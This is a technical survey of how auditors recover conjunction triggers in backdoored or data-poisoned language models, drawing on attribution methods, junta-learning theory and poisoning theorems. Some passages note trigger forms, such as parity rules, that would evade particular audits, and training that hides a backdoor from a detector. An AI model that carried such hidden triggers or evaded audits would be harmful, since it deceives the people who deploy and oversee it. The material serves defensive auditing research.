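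With white-box access, an auditor can look for the trigger without deleting tokens. *Patcher* (2026) starts from one reported prompt and its unsafe response, and measures how sensitive the response's probability is to small changes in each token's internal vector. It then clusters the tokens into likely trigger parts and ordinary context, so the auditor doesn't need to know k. The weakness of such gradient methods is that if the model is already certain to misbehave, a small change to a token's vector may have little effect even where deleting the token would stop the behaviour.

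Deletion and gradients will not reveal a feature that must be absent for the backdoor to fire, because the triggered prompt already lacks it. To find such a feature, the auditor has to add candidate features to the prompt in groups. If adding a group stops the behaviour, binary search within that group identifies the feature responsible.

### Masking designs for noisy outputs

The methods so far rely on a yes/no output and a rule that is close to a single AND. *SPEX* handles the harder case where the output is a real number and many groups of words affect it. It assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and searches for them without listing every set of words. Fitting a coefficient to every set would be impractical, since 512 words contain about 288 billion sets of five.

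The masks follow a pattern that sorts the coefficients into bins. Each word gets a random eight-bit label. For each of the 256 possible selections of bit positions, one mask keeps the words whose labels have an odd number of 1s in those positions. Each set of words has a combined label, with a 1 in every position where an odd number of its words have a 1. The coefficients of sets with the same combined label go in the same bin, and a Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives the sum of each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.

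To identify the set behind a large total, *SPEX* reruns all 256 masks about 50 times. In each rerun it picks a group of words and swaps kept for masked on every word in the group. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if its set contains an odd number of words from the group, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The signs in a bin therefore show whether the dominant set contains an odd or even number of words from each group. The groups come from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code in digital communications, and its decoder uses this information to list the words in the set. With the settings in the experiments, basic decoding always succeeds if the size of the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so it can recover a set of three words despite two wrong signs. A more elaborate decoder also tries reversing the least reliable signs.

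The whole procedure uses three independent sets of labels. Once the decoder finds a coefficient in one of them, it subtracts that coefficient from the matching bins in the other two. A bin that held two large coefficients may then hold only one, which the decoder can read in the next round.

For an input of 512 words, this takes 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 runs of the model, all fixed in advance. A smaller version with 16 bins takes 2,448. Both require far more runs than 90 random maskings, so an auditor should try the simple methods first if the output is a clear yes or no.

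*SPEX* should work well for a short conjunction. With the output written as 1 or 0, the three-feature Norvane trigger has eight Fourier coefficients of size 1/8, which fall into eight different bins about 97 per cent of the time. A ten-feature trigger has 1,024 coefficients of size 1/1,024, far more than the bins can separate, and only about 38 of the 39,168 masked prompts would contain the whole trigger. Binary search would need about 90 queries to recover the ten-feature trigger.

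#### How well the expansion fits

Faithfulness is the share of the variation in a model's output over random maskings that the recovered expansion predicts. The experiments used a small classifier for film reviews and a three-billion-parameter Llama model for questions. The additive methods in the comparison score each feature separately and do not account for combinations.

| Task | Features per input | *SPEX* | Best additive method |
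|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 512–1,013 words | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Questions about a passage | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Questions across several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

For the long reviews, the expansion used only about 86 coefficients on average. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that, in several language models, a few interactions were strong and the vast majority were close to zero. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that ordinary behaviour has few large coefficients. High faithfulness is weaker evidence about a long trigger, because an expansion that misses a rarely firing rule still scores almost as high.

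In one 128-sentence example, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that such annotations are flat lists. They can confirm that a method picked relevant text, but not that the model combined it as the interaction describes. For a backdoor, the auditor can check directly how the model combines the suspected parts by running every combination of them, which takes eight prompts for three parts.

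### ProxySPEX

*ProxySPEX* reaches the same faithfulness with about a tenth as many model runs. It masks words at random, then trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's output from the mask. These are small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. An exact formula converts the trees into a Fourier expansion, and the largest coefficients, about 200 of them, preserve nearly all of the accuracy.

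Trees use the pattern described earlier, in which sets with large coefficients tend to have smaller subsets with large coefficients. *ProxySPEX* measured this on film reviews and image captions. For a typical set with one of the largest coefficients, more than 80 per cent of the sets made by dropping one member also had one of the largest. This pattern lets a tree find a conjunction one feature at a time. When half the words are masked at random, the Norvane backdoor fires on a quarter of the prompts that keep "Norvane" and on none that lack it, so the tree splits on that word. The backdoor fires on half of the prompts that keep both "Norvane" and the year, and on every prompt that keeps all three parts of the trigger.

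The experiments used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, or 9,216 to 36,864 for 512 words. With 9,216 masks, a ten-feature trigger would fire about nine times, and roughly one irrelevant word would be present in all nine by chance. Masking fewer words would help, because the same trigger fires on 35 per cent of prompts if the auditor keeps 90 per cent of the words.

The trees did poorly on artificial functions with large coefficients only on sets of five features and none on their subsets. A trigger that fires when an odd number of features are present has this form, so an attacker who expected a tree-based audit might choose it over an AND.

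Modeling interactions isn't always necessary. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads (components that move information between words) that a model needs for arithmetic. A method that scored each head separately did about as well with 300 evaluations as *ProxySPEX* did with 500, though *ProxySPEX* originally used ten times that many. Near a triggered prompt, single-feature effects are likewise enough to identify the parts of a conjunction, but interactions are needed to show that the parts work only together.

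### The Möbius basis

The Möbius expansion represents a conjunction much more compactly. It writes the output as

f(x) = Σ a(S), summed over every set S whose features are all present in x.

An AND of k trigger features has a single term, with a(S) = 1 when S is the full set of those features. The Fourier expansion of the same rule has 2^k terms.

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) uses this basis to connect the problem to group testing. Removing a group of features deletes every term that includes any of them and leaves the other terms unchanged. An auditor can therefore find the features in a term by removing different groups and checking whether the term remains. This is similar to the binary search, except that the groups are chosen in advance. If there are K terms of at most t features each, the method needs on the order of K·t·log n maskings. The proof assumes that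 each term's set of features is random, which may not hold for language, where words that interact in pairs often also interact in larger groups.

Noise is the main obstacle. A Möbius coefficient on j features adds and subtracts 2^j outputs, so independent errors of size σ in the outputs produce an error of about σ·2^(j/2) in the coefficient. With σ = 0.05, this is 0.14 for three features but 1.6 for ten, which is larger than the term the auditor wants to find. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all the masks, so its error doesn't grow with the number of features. With 39,168 masks and the same σ, the error is about 0.00025. But the Fourier coefficients of a ten-feature AND are only about 0.001, so neither basis makes a long conjunction easy to find in noisy outputs.

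Kang and colleagues also gave a noise-tolerant version with a proof, under the assumption that the noise stays moderate relative to the terms. Many of the same researchers later worked on *SPEX*, which reports that the Möbius algorithm fails in practice because it amplifies noise. Their solution is to estimate the Fourier coefficients first and convert them afterwards with

a(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ f̂(T), summed over every set T that contains S.

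In the Norvane example, the coefficient on all three features is −1/8, and multiplying it by (−2)³ gives a Möbius term of 1. Each pair has a coefficient of 1/8, which cancels against the −1/8 of the full set and leaves a Möbius term of 0. If the decoder had missed the coefficient on the full set, each pair would get a Möbius term of 1/2, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that any two features partly activate the backdoor. Running three prompts, each with a different pair of the features, would correct the mistake.

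### The same expansion inside the model

*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) analyzes internal units instead of words, recording each unit as on or off. Its method adapts the Goldreich-Levin algorithm, which repeatedly splits up all possible sets of units, estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each part, and drops any part whose sum is below a threshold.

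Applying the algorithm to internal units requires two changes. Most on/off patterns never occur on real inputs, so Activation Spectroscopy treats the output as zero there. Units that always agree can also produce large coefficients on large sets when one unit would explain the output just as well. The method therefore rejects a unit if the units already chosen make it redundant.

Reing and colleagues' method estimated influences to within 0.04 of the truth, in total variation distance, on an artificial function with four relevant inputs and 96 random ones. The best competing method's error was 0.25. They then applied their method to a RoBERTa model that classifies emotions in text. It found sets of up to four units in one layer, and altering at least one of these sets changed the classification for 32.4 per cent of 6,400 sentences. Altering single units gave a different result from altering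 the group in only 0.96 per cent of cases, so clear joint effects were rare.

An auditor could use the method to look for units that combine the parts of a trigger. On ordinary text, the coefficients of a rarely triggered backdoor would fall below any practical threshold, so the auditor would have to use masked versions of the triggered prompt as inputs.

### UNMASK

UNMASK applies local influence to real backdoors. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) designed it for models that start from a fully masked answer and fill in many positions at once, instead of writing from left to right. UNMASK requires white-box access but no example of the trigger.

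UNMASK masks each token in a prompt in turn and measures how much the model's first-step predictions for the answer change, averaged over the five positions that change most. This average is the token's influence score. UNMASK also compares the probability the model assigns to the token in context with the probability it assigns when the whole prompt is masked, and gives a high independence score to a token that the context does not make more likely. It multiplies the two scores and flags the prompt if the highest product exceeds a threshold set on clean prompts. A prompt of m tokens needs m + 2 single-step predictions, which run as one batch in less than a second.

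Across 40 backdoored models, UNMASK detected 99.3 per cent of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The best of seven older defences, adapted to these models, detected 54.8 per cent. On average, UNMASK's highest-scoring token was the trigger in over 99 per cent of triggered prompts.

Influence alone was much less reliable. It caught 96 per cent of triggered prompts for a backdoor that inserted malicious code, but only 5 per cent for one that inserted chosen content into answers. Removing ordinary words also changes the answer, and the independence score helps to separate them from triggers. Left-to-right models can't directly fill in a missing word from the text on both sides, so an auditor of such a model would need another way to compute the score.

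Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the model to hide the change in its first-step predictions. In the one configuration they tried, this training cut the backdoor's success rate from 82 to 6 per cent.

### Tests on triggers with several parts

In a partial test of UNMASK, Wang and colleagues trained models on two trigger phrases of two tokens and one of three, each with four kinds of planted behaviour. UNMASK caught every triggered prompt in seven of the eight two-token cases and 85 per cent in the other. For the three-token phrase, "beautiful butterfly gone", it caught between 61 and 100 per cent across the four behaviours. Some decline is to be expected because UNMASK masks one token at a time, and the rest of the phrase can make the missing token easier to predict.

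These phrases may not be true conjunctions. Wang and colleagues measured how often the backdoors fired with the whole phrase and with none of it, but not with part of it, so a single word may have been enough to trigger them. They reported whether UNMASK detected the phrases, but not whether it located every word. UNMASK returns only the highest-scoring position, which would be one of the Norvane trigger's three parts. That trigger's year and file type also fit naturally into a coding request, which would lower their independence scores. However, UNMASK detected every triggered prompt when the trigger was a common word such as "given" or "function".

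*Patcher* describes its clustering step as suitable for multi-token and composite triggers. The experiments with *SPEX*, *ProxySPEX*, the Möbius transform and Activation Spectroscopy used artificial functions and ordinary models, with no planted backdoor.

The nearest case is a modified trolley problem that *SPEX* gave to GPT-4o mini. The trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but the model answered wrongly 92.1 per cent of the time. The analysis found a four-way interaction between "pulling", "lever" and the two uses of "trolley" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The wording of the familiar puzzle seems to have acted as an accidental trigger. Nobody knew the true rule, so the experiment can't show whether those four words were the whole trigger.

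A proper test would use a backdoor triggered by a conjunction of ordinary words scattered through a long prompt, confirm that partial triggers don't activate it, and count how often each method recovers the whole trigger. The two-word backdoors of Huang and colleagues would be a natural starting point.

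## Which hardness results for learning juntas apply to conjunctions

The methods for recovering a trigger from one triggered prompt need query access, because the auditor has to run edited copies of the prompt. An auditor who has only logs must work out the rule from prompts that other people wrote. Learning theorists study an idealized version of this problem called junta learning. Blum and Langley posed it in 1994, and nobody has found a fast general solution. A conjunction trigger is a junta, but most of the hardness results for juntas don't apply to it, because they rest on rules that behave very differently from an AND.

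### The problem and the brute-force solution

The learner receives uniformly random inputs and the outputs of an unknown k-junta on n features, and has to find the features that determine the output. Learning the function is then easy, because k features have only 2^k combinations and the learner can look up the output for each one in the examples.

A modest number of examples is enough to identify the rule, but the computation is difficult. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, a standard bound in Servedio's survey implies that about 790,000 examples rule out every wrong rule with 99 per cent probability. Brute force checks each set of ten features for two examples that agree on all ten but have different outputs, which would prove the set wrong. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 sets, so a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 8 million years.

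Brute force generally takes about n^k steps. This is feasible for a three-feature trigger, since 1,000 features have only 166 million sets of three. The hardness results are about what happens as k grows.

### Faster algorithms and the matrix multiplication exponent

Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio (2003), in *Learning Juntas*, gave the first algorithm that lowers the exponent by a constant factor. It looks for a single relevant feature, splits the examples by that feature's value, and repeats the search in each part. To find a relevant feature, it tries two methods:

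1. Estimate the Fourier coefficient of every set of up to t features. Each coefficient of a k-junta is a whole-number multiple of 1/2^k, so with enough examples the learner can round its estimate to the exact value. If a set has a nonzero coefficient, every feature in it is relevant.
2. If all those coefficients are zero, write the function as a polynomial modulo 2, treat each product of up to k − t features as one unknown, and solve the resulting linear equations.

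Mossel and colleagues proved that one of the two methods always works if t is more than 2k/3. If a function outputs its two values unequally often, it must have a nonzero coefficient on some nonempty set of at most 2k/3 features, so the first method finds it. If it outputs them equally often and has no nonzero coefficient on small sets, it must have low degree modulo 2, so the second method finds it.

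The first method takes about n^t steps. The second solves a system of linear equations with about n^(k−t) unknowns. Solving N linear equations takes about N^ω operations, as does multiplying two N-by-N matrices, where ω is the matrix multiplication exponent. The second method therefore takes about n^(ω(k−t)) steps. The two running times are equal when t = ωk/(ω + 1), so the algorithm takes about n^(ωk/(ω + 1)) steps.

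Valiant's *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas* speeds up the first method. If the coefficient on a set S is nonzero, the output is correlated with the product of the features in S. For every set of features half the size of S, the learner records the product of those features on each example as a vector, then makes a second copy of the vector multiplied by the outputs. When S is split into two halves, the original vector for one half is correlated with the multiplied vector for the other, while the other pairs look random.

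Comparing all pairs would take as long as before. *An Illuminating Algorithm for the Light Bulb Problem* (Alman, 2018) gives a simple way to avoid this. It divides N vectors into N^(2/3) groups, combines each group into one vector to amplify strong correlations, and compares all the groups with a single matrix multiplication. It then searches only the two groups that stand out. This takes about N^(2ω/3) steps, the same as the best earlier method. The search over sets of size t then takes n^(ωt/3) steps instead of n^t, and the balance moves to t = 3k/4, for a total of n^(ωk/4).

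The exponents in both running times fell in late 2026, when the value of ω became known. The best upper bound had been about 2.371 since 2024. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended an OpenAI proof that ω is at most 9/4 to every field, including arithmetic modulo 2, which the junta algorithms use. In November, OpenAI released a proof of the matching lower bound. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof comes with a formal version of the result, ω = 9/4 over every field, for the proof checker Lean.

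| Method | Power of n | As published | With ω = 9/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | k | k | k |
| Mossel and colleagues | ωk/(ω + 1) | 0.704k | 0.692k |
| Valiant, exact outputs | ωk/4 | under 0.60k | 0.5625k |
| Valiant, outputs with random errors | ωk/3 | under 0.80k | 0.75k |

For 1,000 features and k = 10, the new value of ω makes Valiant's method about eight times faster in theory, reducing the number of steps from roughly 10^17.8 to 10^16.9. These figures omit constants, which are large for the fastest known matrix multiplication algorithms, and Maier notes that the result would not change practical computing.

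Because 9/4 is exact, faster matrix multiplication cannot lower these exponents further, so any improvement needs a different algorithm. In *Open problem*, Blum offered $200 for an algorithm that takes n^(0.499k) steps. Even if ω had been 2, as many researchers expected, Valiant's algorithm would have had an exponent of 0.5k, just above Blum's target. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) still listed the algorithms of Mossel and colleagues and of Valiant as the state of the art for uniform examples.

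An auditor's features may also be template slots with several options each. *A Faster Algorithm Enumerating Relevant Features over Finite Fields* (Nanashima, 2019) extends the approach to features with q values, where q is a prime or a prime power. The running time is about n^(ωk/3), or n^(0.75k) with the new exponent.

### Why parity is the hard case

A parity rule fires when an odd number of its k features are present. In ±1 notation, it is the product of those features, so all its Fourier weight is on the full set of k. On uniform inputs, any group of k − 1 or fewer features is uncorrelated with the output, so an auditor who tests nine features of a ten-feature rule finds no correlation between them and the output.

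The statistical-query model makes this difficulty precise. In this model the learner never sees individual examples. It can only ask for the average of some yes/no property of an input and its output, and receives an answer that may be off by up to τ. Estimates of firing rates and Fourier coefficients from logs have this form. If the learner makes q queries, Mossel and colleagues state, it can learn k-juntas on uniform inputs only if

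q/τ² ≥ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k features.

The bound follows from Parseval's theorem. The answer to a query depends on the hidden parity, a product of features, only through the query's correlation with it. The squares of a query's correlations with the different parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of the correlations can exceed τ in absolute value. For every other parity, the same uninformative answer is within the tolerance τ. Each query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² of the C(n, k) candidates. With n = 1,000, k = 10 and a tolerance of one in a million, the learner needs at least 260 billion queries.

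A learner that sees individual examples can do better than the bound. If the outputs are exact, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination can identify a parity on 1,000 features from slightly more than 1,000 examples. This method fails if even a few outputs are wrong, because adding equations also adds their errors. Servedio reports that for parities of any size on n features with a constant error rate, the best known algorithm takes time 2^(O(n/log n)).

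When outputs are exact, the hardest rules are, in Blum's words, "similar to parity functions, but not exactly". His candidate splits the k features into groups A and B, takes the parity of A and the majority vote of B, and fires when the two results differ. A learner could guess A and then find B, because majority shows up in single-feature correlations. Or it could guess half of B and keep only the examples in which those features are all absent, which fixes the vote and leaves a parity to solve. Guessing takes the most steps, about n^(k/3), when A contains a third of the features. No faster method for this rule was known when Blum set out the problem, though n^(k/3) is still well below the n^(0.5625k) of the best general algorithm.

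Parities are easy to learn with query access. Flipping any one feature of a parity always changes the output, so each feature has an influence of 1. An auditor can find all of the parity's features by querying one prompt and then flipping its features one at a time, which takes 1,001 queries for 1,000 features.

### Hardness based on encryption

The statistical-query bound applies only to learners that use averages. To rule out every efficient learner, theorists have to assume that some other problem is hard. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) uses learning with errors (LWE), a problem on which much of modern encryption depends. In LWE, someone has a secret list of m numbers and publishes many random weighted sums of them, modulo some number, each with a small random error. The task is to tell these sums from random numbers.

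Vardi proves that polynomial-time learning of k-juntas is impossible under either of two assumptions, with different thresholds for k:

- If no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^(o(m)), meaning with an exponent that grows more slowly than m, the result covers any k that grows faster than log log n · log log log n.
- If, for one fixed β between 1/2 and 1, no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^(O(m^β)), it covers k of order (log n)^(1/β − 1) · (log log n)² or more. For β = 2/3, this is √(log n) · (log log n)².

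The first assumption is stronger and gives a lower threshold. It also implies that brute force, which takes time n^(O(k)), is nearly optimal. For k up to about log n, and under a mild condition on how k grows, no learner can run in time n^(o(k/(log k · log log n))).

The proof disguises decryption as a junta:

1. Encrypt random bits with a public key. Each encrypted message is an example, and the bit inside it is the output. Anyone can produce such examples, but computing the output from the message alone requires the secret key.
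2. Cut the secret key into short blocks. For each block, list every value it could have, with the contribution each value would make to decrypting the message. Written in binary, these lists are the features.
3. Decryption now reads only one entry per block, the one for the block's true value. The output therefore depends on only a few of the features, and the secret key determines which.
4. A learner that could predict the outputs would be decrypting messages without the key, and could be turned into an algorithm for LWE.

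About half of the examples in this construction have output 1, so the learner sees plenty of "triggered" examples, but it still can't do noticeably better than random guessing. With a conjunction trigger, triggered examples are scarce, but the auditor needs only a handful of them to identify the rule.

The rule in the proof is also very different from a conjunction. It adds the selected entries modulo a number and checks which half of the range the sum falls in. Like parity, the result depends on all of them at once.

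Vardi's theorem holds even if the learner may return any prediction method, not only a junta. However, it covers only learners that receive random examples, not those that can make queries. It also requires the learner to succeed on every input distribution, and the hard distribution in the proof has strongly dependent features, all computed from the same message. Nanashima wrote in 2019 that there was no convincing argument for hardness on uniform inputs, and Vardi leaves that case open. Finally, the theorem concerns growing k. If k is fixed at three or five, brute force already runs in polynomial time.

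*New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) cites a bound of n^(Ω(k)) for arbitrary distributions. The bound assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard logical satisfiability problems are to solve. Vardi says that hardness under common assumptions was previously an open question for learners that may return any hypothesis, so this earlier bound presumably applies only to learners that must return a junta.

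### Learning a conjunction from triggered examples

A conjunction needs none of this machinery. Servedio presents the elimination algorithm, which dates from 1984. In its simplest form, for triggers that only require features to be present, it has three steps:

1. Start with every feature on the list as a suspect.
2. For each triggered example, cross off the suspects that are absent from it.
3. Return the conjunction of the remaining suspects.

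The algorithm never crosses off a required feature, and it ignores the untriggered examples.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each present in 1 per cent of prompts independently of the others. A triggered prompt then contains about 100 features besides those in the trigger. On average, one of these also appears in a second triggered prompt, and 0.01 appear in both the second and a third. The features shared by all three prompts are therefore exactly the trigger about 99 per cent of the time, and finding them only requires comparing three short lists.

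The auditor needs the same number of triggered prompts whatever the trigger's length, but collecting them takes longer when the trigger is longer. With k = 3, one prompt in a million is triggered, so collecting three takes about 3 million log entries on average. With k = 5, it takes about 30 billion. Finding a triggered example and learning the rule are therefore separate problems for a conjunction, and finding the example is nearly all of the work. If three unconnected users complain about unsafe files and supply their prompts, the auditor needs no logs.

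The statistical-query lower bound for juntas also does not apply to conjunctions. For each feature, an auditor can estimate the fraction of all prompts that trigger the backdoor and lack that feature. For a three-feature trigger on uniform inputs, this fraction is 0 if the feature is in the trigger and 1/16 if it is not. With 1,000 features, the auditor needs q = 1,000 queries with a tolerance τ just under 1/32, so q/τ² is about 1 million. Learning arbitrary three-feature juntas with statistical queries would require q/τ² to be at least 166 million.

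#### Where elimination needs help

If the trigger can require features to be absent, the algorithm must also start with 10,000 candidate conditions of the form "this feature is absent". It can rule one out only when the feature appears in a triggered prompt, and each feature appears in 1 per cent of them. After three triggered prompts, about 9,700 of these candidates remain, and reducing the expected number to 0.01 takes about 1,400 triggered prompts. An auditor with query access can avoid collecting that many by adding the features to a triggered prompt in groups.

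Features that always occur together cause a different problem. If all three complaints come from Norvane's engineers, whose tool puts the same header on every prompt, the learner can't rule out the header as part of the trigger. The resulting rule is accurate on Norvane's traffic, which is all the learning guarantee covers, but it misses prompts from other users that contain the three trigger features without the header. Querying the model on one triggering prompt with the header removed will correct the error, but collecting more logs from the same tool will not.

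Mistakes in the outputs can be more damaging. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, the model writes an unsafe file on one untriggered prompt in 100,000. If the backdoor fires on one prompt in a million, ten out of eleven apparent firings are false, and strict elimination discards every trigger feature. Counting how often each feature appears still works, because a trigger feature appears in about 10 per cent of apparent firings, compared with 1 per cent for an irrelevant feature. In 200 apparent firings, which take about 18 million log entries to collect, a trigger feature appears about 20 times and an irrelevant one about twice. Servedio notes that conjunctions can still be learned efficiently when random errors affect any fixed share of outputs below half, whereas researchers generally believe that no polynomial-time method exists for parity with such errors.

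### Two hardness results that do cover conjunctions

Finding the shortest conjunction that fits the data is hard if the examples can be arbitrary. Suppose 40 suspect features survive elimination because they all appear in every triggered prompt. The auditor might look for a small subset of them such that every untriggered prompt lacks at least one feature in the subset. This is the set-cover problem, which is to cover a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible. Here the items are the untriggered prompts, and each feature covers the ones that lack it. Blum points out that deciding whether any conjunction of k features fits the data is therefore probably hard, even when k is only about log n.

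That result applies only to finding a short rule, because the long rule with all 40 suspects also fits the data and can be used to predict outputs. The result matters to an investigator who wants to know what the attacker chose. An auditor with query access can avoid the problem by deleting the suspects from a triggered prompt one at a time.

The other result concerns data that no conjunction fits exactly. In agnostic learning, the outputs can be anything, and the learner has to predict nearly as well as the best conjunction would. Servedio reports that an efficient agnostic learner for conjunctions would also give an efficient learner for ORs of many conjunctions, which researchers have sought without success since 1984. This result is relevant to real models because they may have learned their trigger only roughly. The difficulty again comes from long conjunctions, since for a three-feature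 trigger the auditor can score all 166 million sets of three features and keep the best.

### Triggers that combine their features in other ways

An attacker might use several conjunctions, so that the backdoor fires on "Norvane, 2027 and YAML" or on three features that involve another company. Plain elimination then fails, because triggered prompts of the two kinds have no required feature in common. In a fix Servedio describes, the learner treats each pair of features as a new feature, present when at least one of the two is present, and runs elimination on the pairs. This works because a trigger with two alternatives is an AND of such pairs, such as "Norvane or the other company". With 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs, but after elimination with four triggered prompts of each kind, only about 0.0006 spurious pairs remain on average. Nearly all of these join a trigger feature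 of one conjunction to an irrelevant feature that happens to appear in all four prompts of the other kind.

With s alternatives, the learner needs groups of s features, and the running time grows as n^(O(s)). Servedio writes that nobody has improved on this for a fixed s in four decades. An auditor who can make queries and get a counterexample to any wrong rule can learn faster. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs* (2025) gives a running time for this setting that is a polynomial in n multiplied by a factor of roughly 2^(√s), down from a previous best of 2^s. With enough alternatives, Vardi's theorem applies to learning from random examples, because any k-junta is an OR of at most 2^k conjunctions of k features each.

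Monotone rules, in which adding a feature never switches the backdoor off, are still easy to learn however they combine their features. One example is a trigger that fires when any three of five features are present. Mossel and colleagues observe that every relevant feature of a monotone junta has a nonzero degree-1 coefficient, so a learner can find the features one by one in time polynomial in n and 2^k. On uniform inputs, each of these coefficients has magnitude at least 1/2^(k−1), and a conjunction's coefficients equal this minimum. By this measure, a conjunction is as hard to learn as any monotone rule, because it fires so rarely.

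A complicated rule can still be easy to learn. If an attacker chose the output for each combination of 20 features by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one of the 20 had a degree-1 coefficient of zero would be at most about 1.6 per cent. A rule is hard to learn from uniform examples only if no small group of features correlates with its output.

This balance depends on each feature being present half the time. If three features are each present in 1 per cent of prompts, their parity fires on 98 per cent of the prompts that contain a given one of them and on 2 per cent of the others, so simple counting reveals it. It also fires on about 3 per cent of all prompts, far too often for a secret trigger. Mossel and colleagues prove that, for almost every choice of feature frequencies, every relevant feature of every junta is correlated with the output. *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better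 Than One* (2008) points out that these correlations can be extremely small.

That paper's remedy is to combine examples from several sources that differ in how often the features occur. With t sources, learning takes about n^(k/t) steps, times factors that depend on k and on how far apart the frequencies are. Two sources give n^(k/2), a lower power of n than Valiant's method. The theorem assumes that all features are equally common within a source, which won't hold for real traffic, but it suggests that an auditor should compare logs from different deployments before pooling them.

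Logs that record successive edits may help too. *Agnostically Learning Juntas from Random Walks* (2008) shows that juntas are learnable in time polynomial in n if each example differs from the previous one by a random change to a single feature. A user who keeps adjusting one prompt produces similar data. The running time also includes a power of 2^(k²), where k is the number of relevant features, and 2^(k²) is 512 for k = 3 but about 10^30 for k = 10.

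#### A rare condition combined with a parity

An attacker could make a trigger both rare and hard to learn by combining the two kinds of rule. Suppose the backdoor requires the name Norvane, which one prompt in 2,000 contains, and an odd number of ten stylistic features, each present half the time. It fires on one prompt in 4,000. After a few triggered prompts, elimination finds only "Norvane". The backdoor fires on half the prompts that contain the name, and among those prompts, no group of fewer than ten features correlates with the output.

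If the outputs are exact and the style features are independent, slightly more than 1,000 prompts that name Norvane are enough to solve for the parity, and the auditor can expect that many in about 2 million log entries. If a tenth of the outputs are wrong, the auditor needs a search whose running time grows as n^(0.75k) at best. More triggered examples would not remove this difficulty, although they would for a pure conjunction.

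Query access makes general juntas manageable again. The auditor takes a triggered and an untriggered prompt and changes one into the other a feature at a time until the output switches, which identifies a relevant feature. The auditor then repeats the search with that feature fixed as present, and again with it fixed as absent. The search can branch into as many as 2^k cases, so it takes time polynomial in n and 2^k. For a pure conjunction, one of the two cases is always constant, so the search never branches. For the Norvane parity, the auditor can take any prompt that names the company and flip the style features one by one. Flipping any of the ten switches the backdoor on or off, and the auditor can correct for errors by repeating each query a few times.

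## Triggers installed through poisoned training data

Most published attacks on language models install the trigger by poisoning. The attacker adds training examples whose labels follow the trigger rule, and the model has to learn the rule from those examples through ordinary training, much as an auditor would have to learn it from logs. If a rule such as a large parity is too hard for the auditor to learn, it should also be too hard for the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) formalizes this idea as a theorem and tests it, including on conjunctions of up to ten strings.

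### Installing a rule means learning it

Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 for triggered inputs and 0 for all others. The argument has four steps:

1. The attacker draws inputs from a distribution D, labels them according to V, and trains a model on them. V reaches the model only through these labels.
2. If the attack works, the model shows the planted behaviour on nearly all triggered inputs from D and on almost no others.
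3. Anyone can then predict V(x) by running the model on x and checking the output. Training followed by this check turns labelled examples into a predictor of V, so it is a learning algorithm for V.
4. A defender who has as many labelled examples from D can run the same training and get an equally good predictor.

If the backdoor fails to fire on a fraction ε₁ of triggered inputs and misfires on a fraction ε₀ of the others, the predictor's error rate is

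ε₁ · Pr[V = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V = 0],

which is never more than the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. Both kinds of error matter, because a model that misbehaves on every input has a perfect attack success rate without having learned V.

A defender can therefore learn any rule that poisoning can install, using no more examples than the attacker did. Poisoning can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, so it can't give an attacker the advantage of a digital signature, where only the holder of a secret key can sign and nobody can work out the key from signed messages. Adding a secret key to the rule doesn't help, because the defender can read the key if it is in the prompt, and if it is in the weights, it got there through the labels. The same argument applies to attackers who poison the human preference ratings that developers use in training.

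### What the defender needs

The theorem assumes that the defender knows everything about the training procedure except V, has the resources to run it, and can recognise the planted behaviour. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples drawn from D, which is the hardest condition to meet for a rare conjunction. Suppose the attacker installed the Norvane trigger by writing 3,000 examples, half of them triggered. If the trigger fires once in 10 million log entries, the defender would have to collect about 15 billion entries to get 1,500 triggered examples. Kaneko treats obtaining the examples as a separate problem and suggests red teaming and investigations of past incidents as sources.

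The poisoned model may itself supply some examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gave 12 poisoned models only the marker that opens a user's turn and let them continue the text in 510 sampling configurations. Many of the outputs closely matched training examples, and the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. But that trigger was the same string in every poisoned example. When Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 short texts from their Harry Potter model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Results for a conjunction that the attacker words differently each time would probably be closer to those from the Harry Potter model.

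Reconstruction, as the theorem defines it, is also weaker than recovering the rule. It requires only a program that predicts whether an input is triggered, and a defender who has the backdoored model and can recognise the bad output can already use the model for this. The limit on what poisoning can install is therefore the more informative half of the result, but it doesn't restrict conjunctions, because they are easy to learn.

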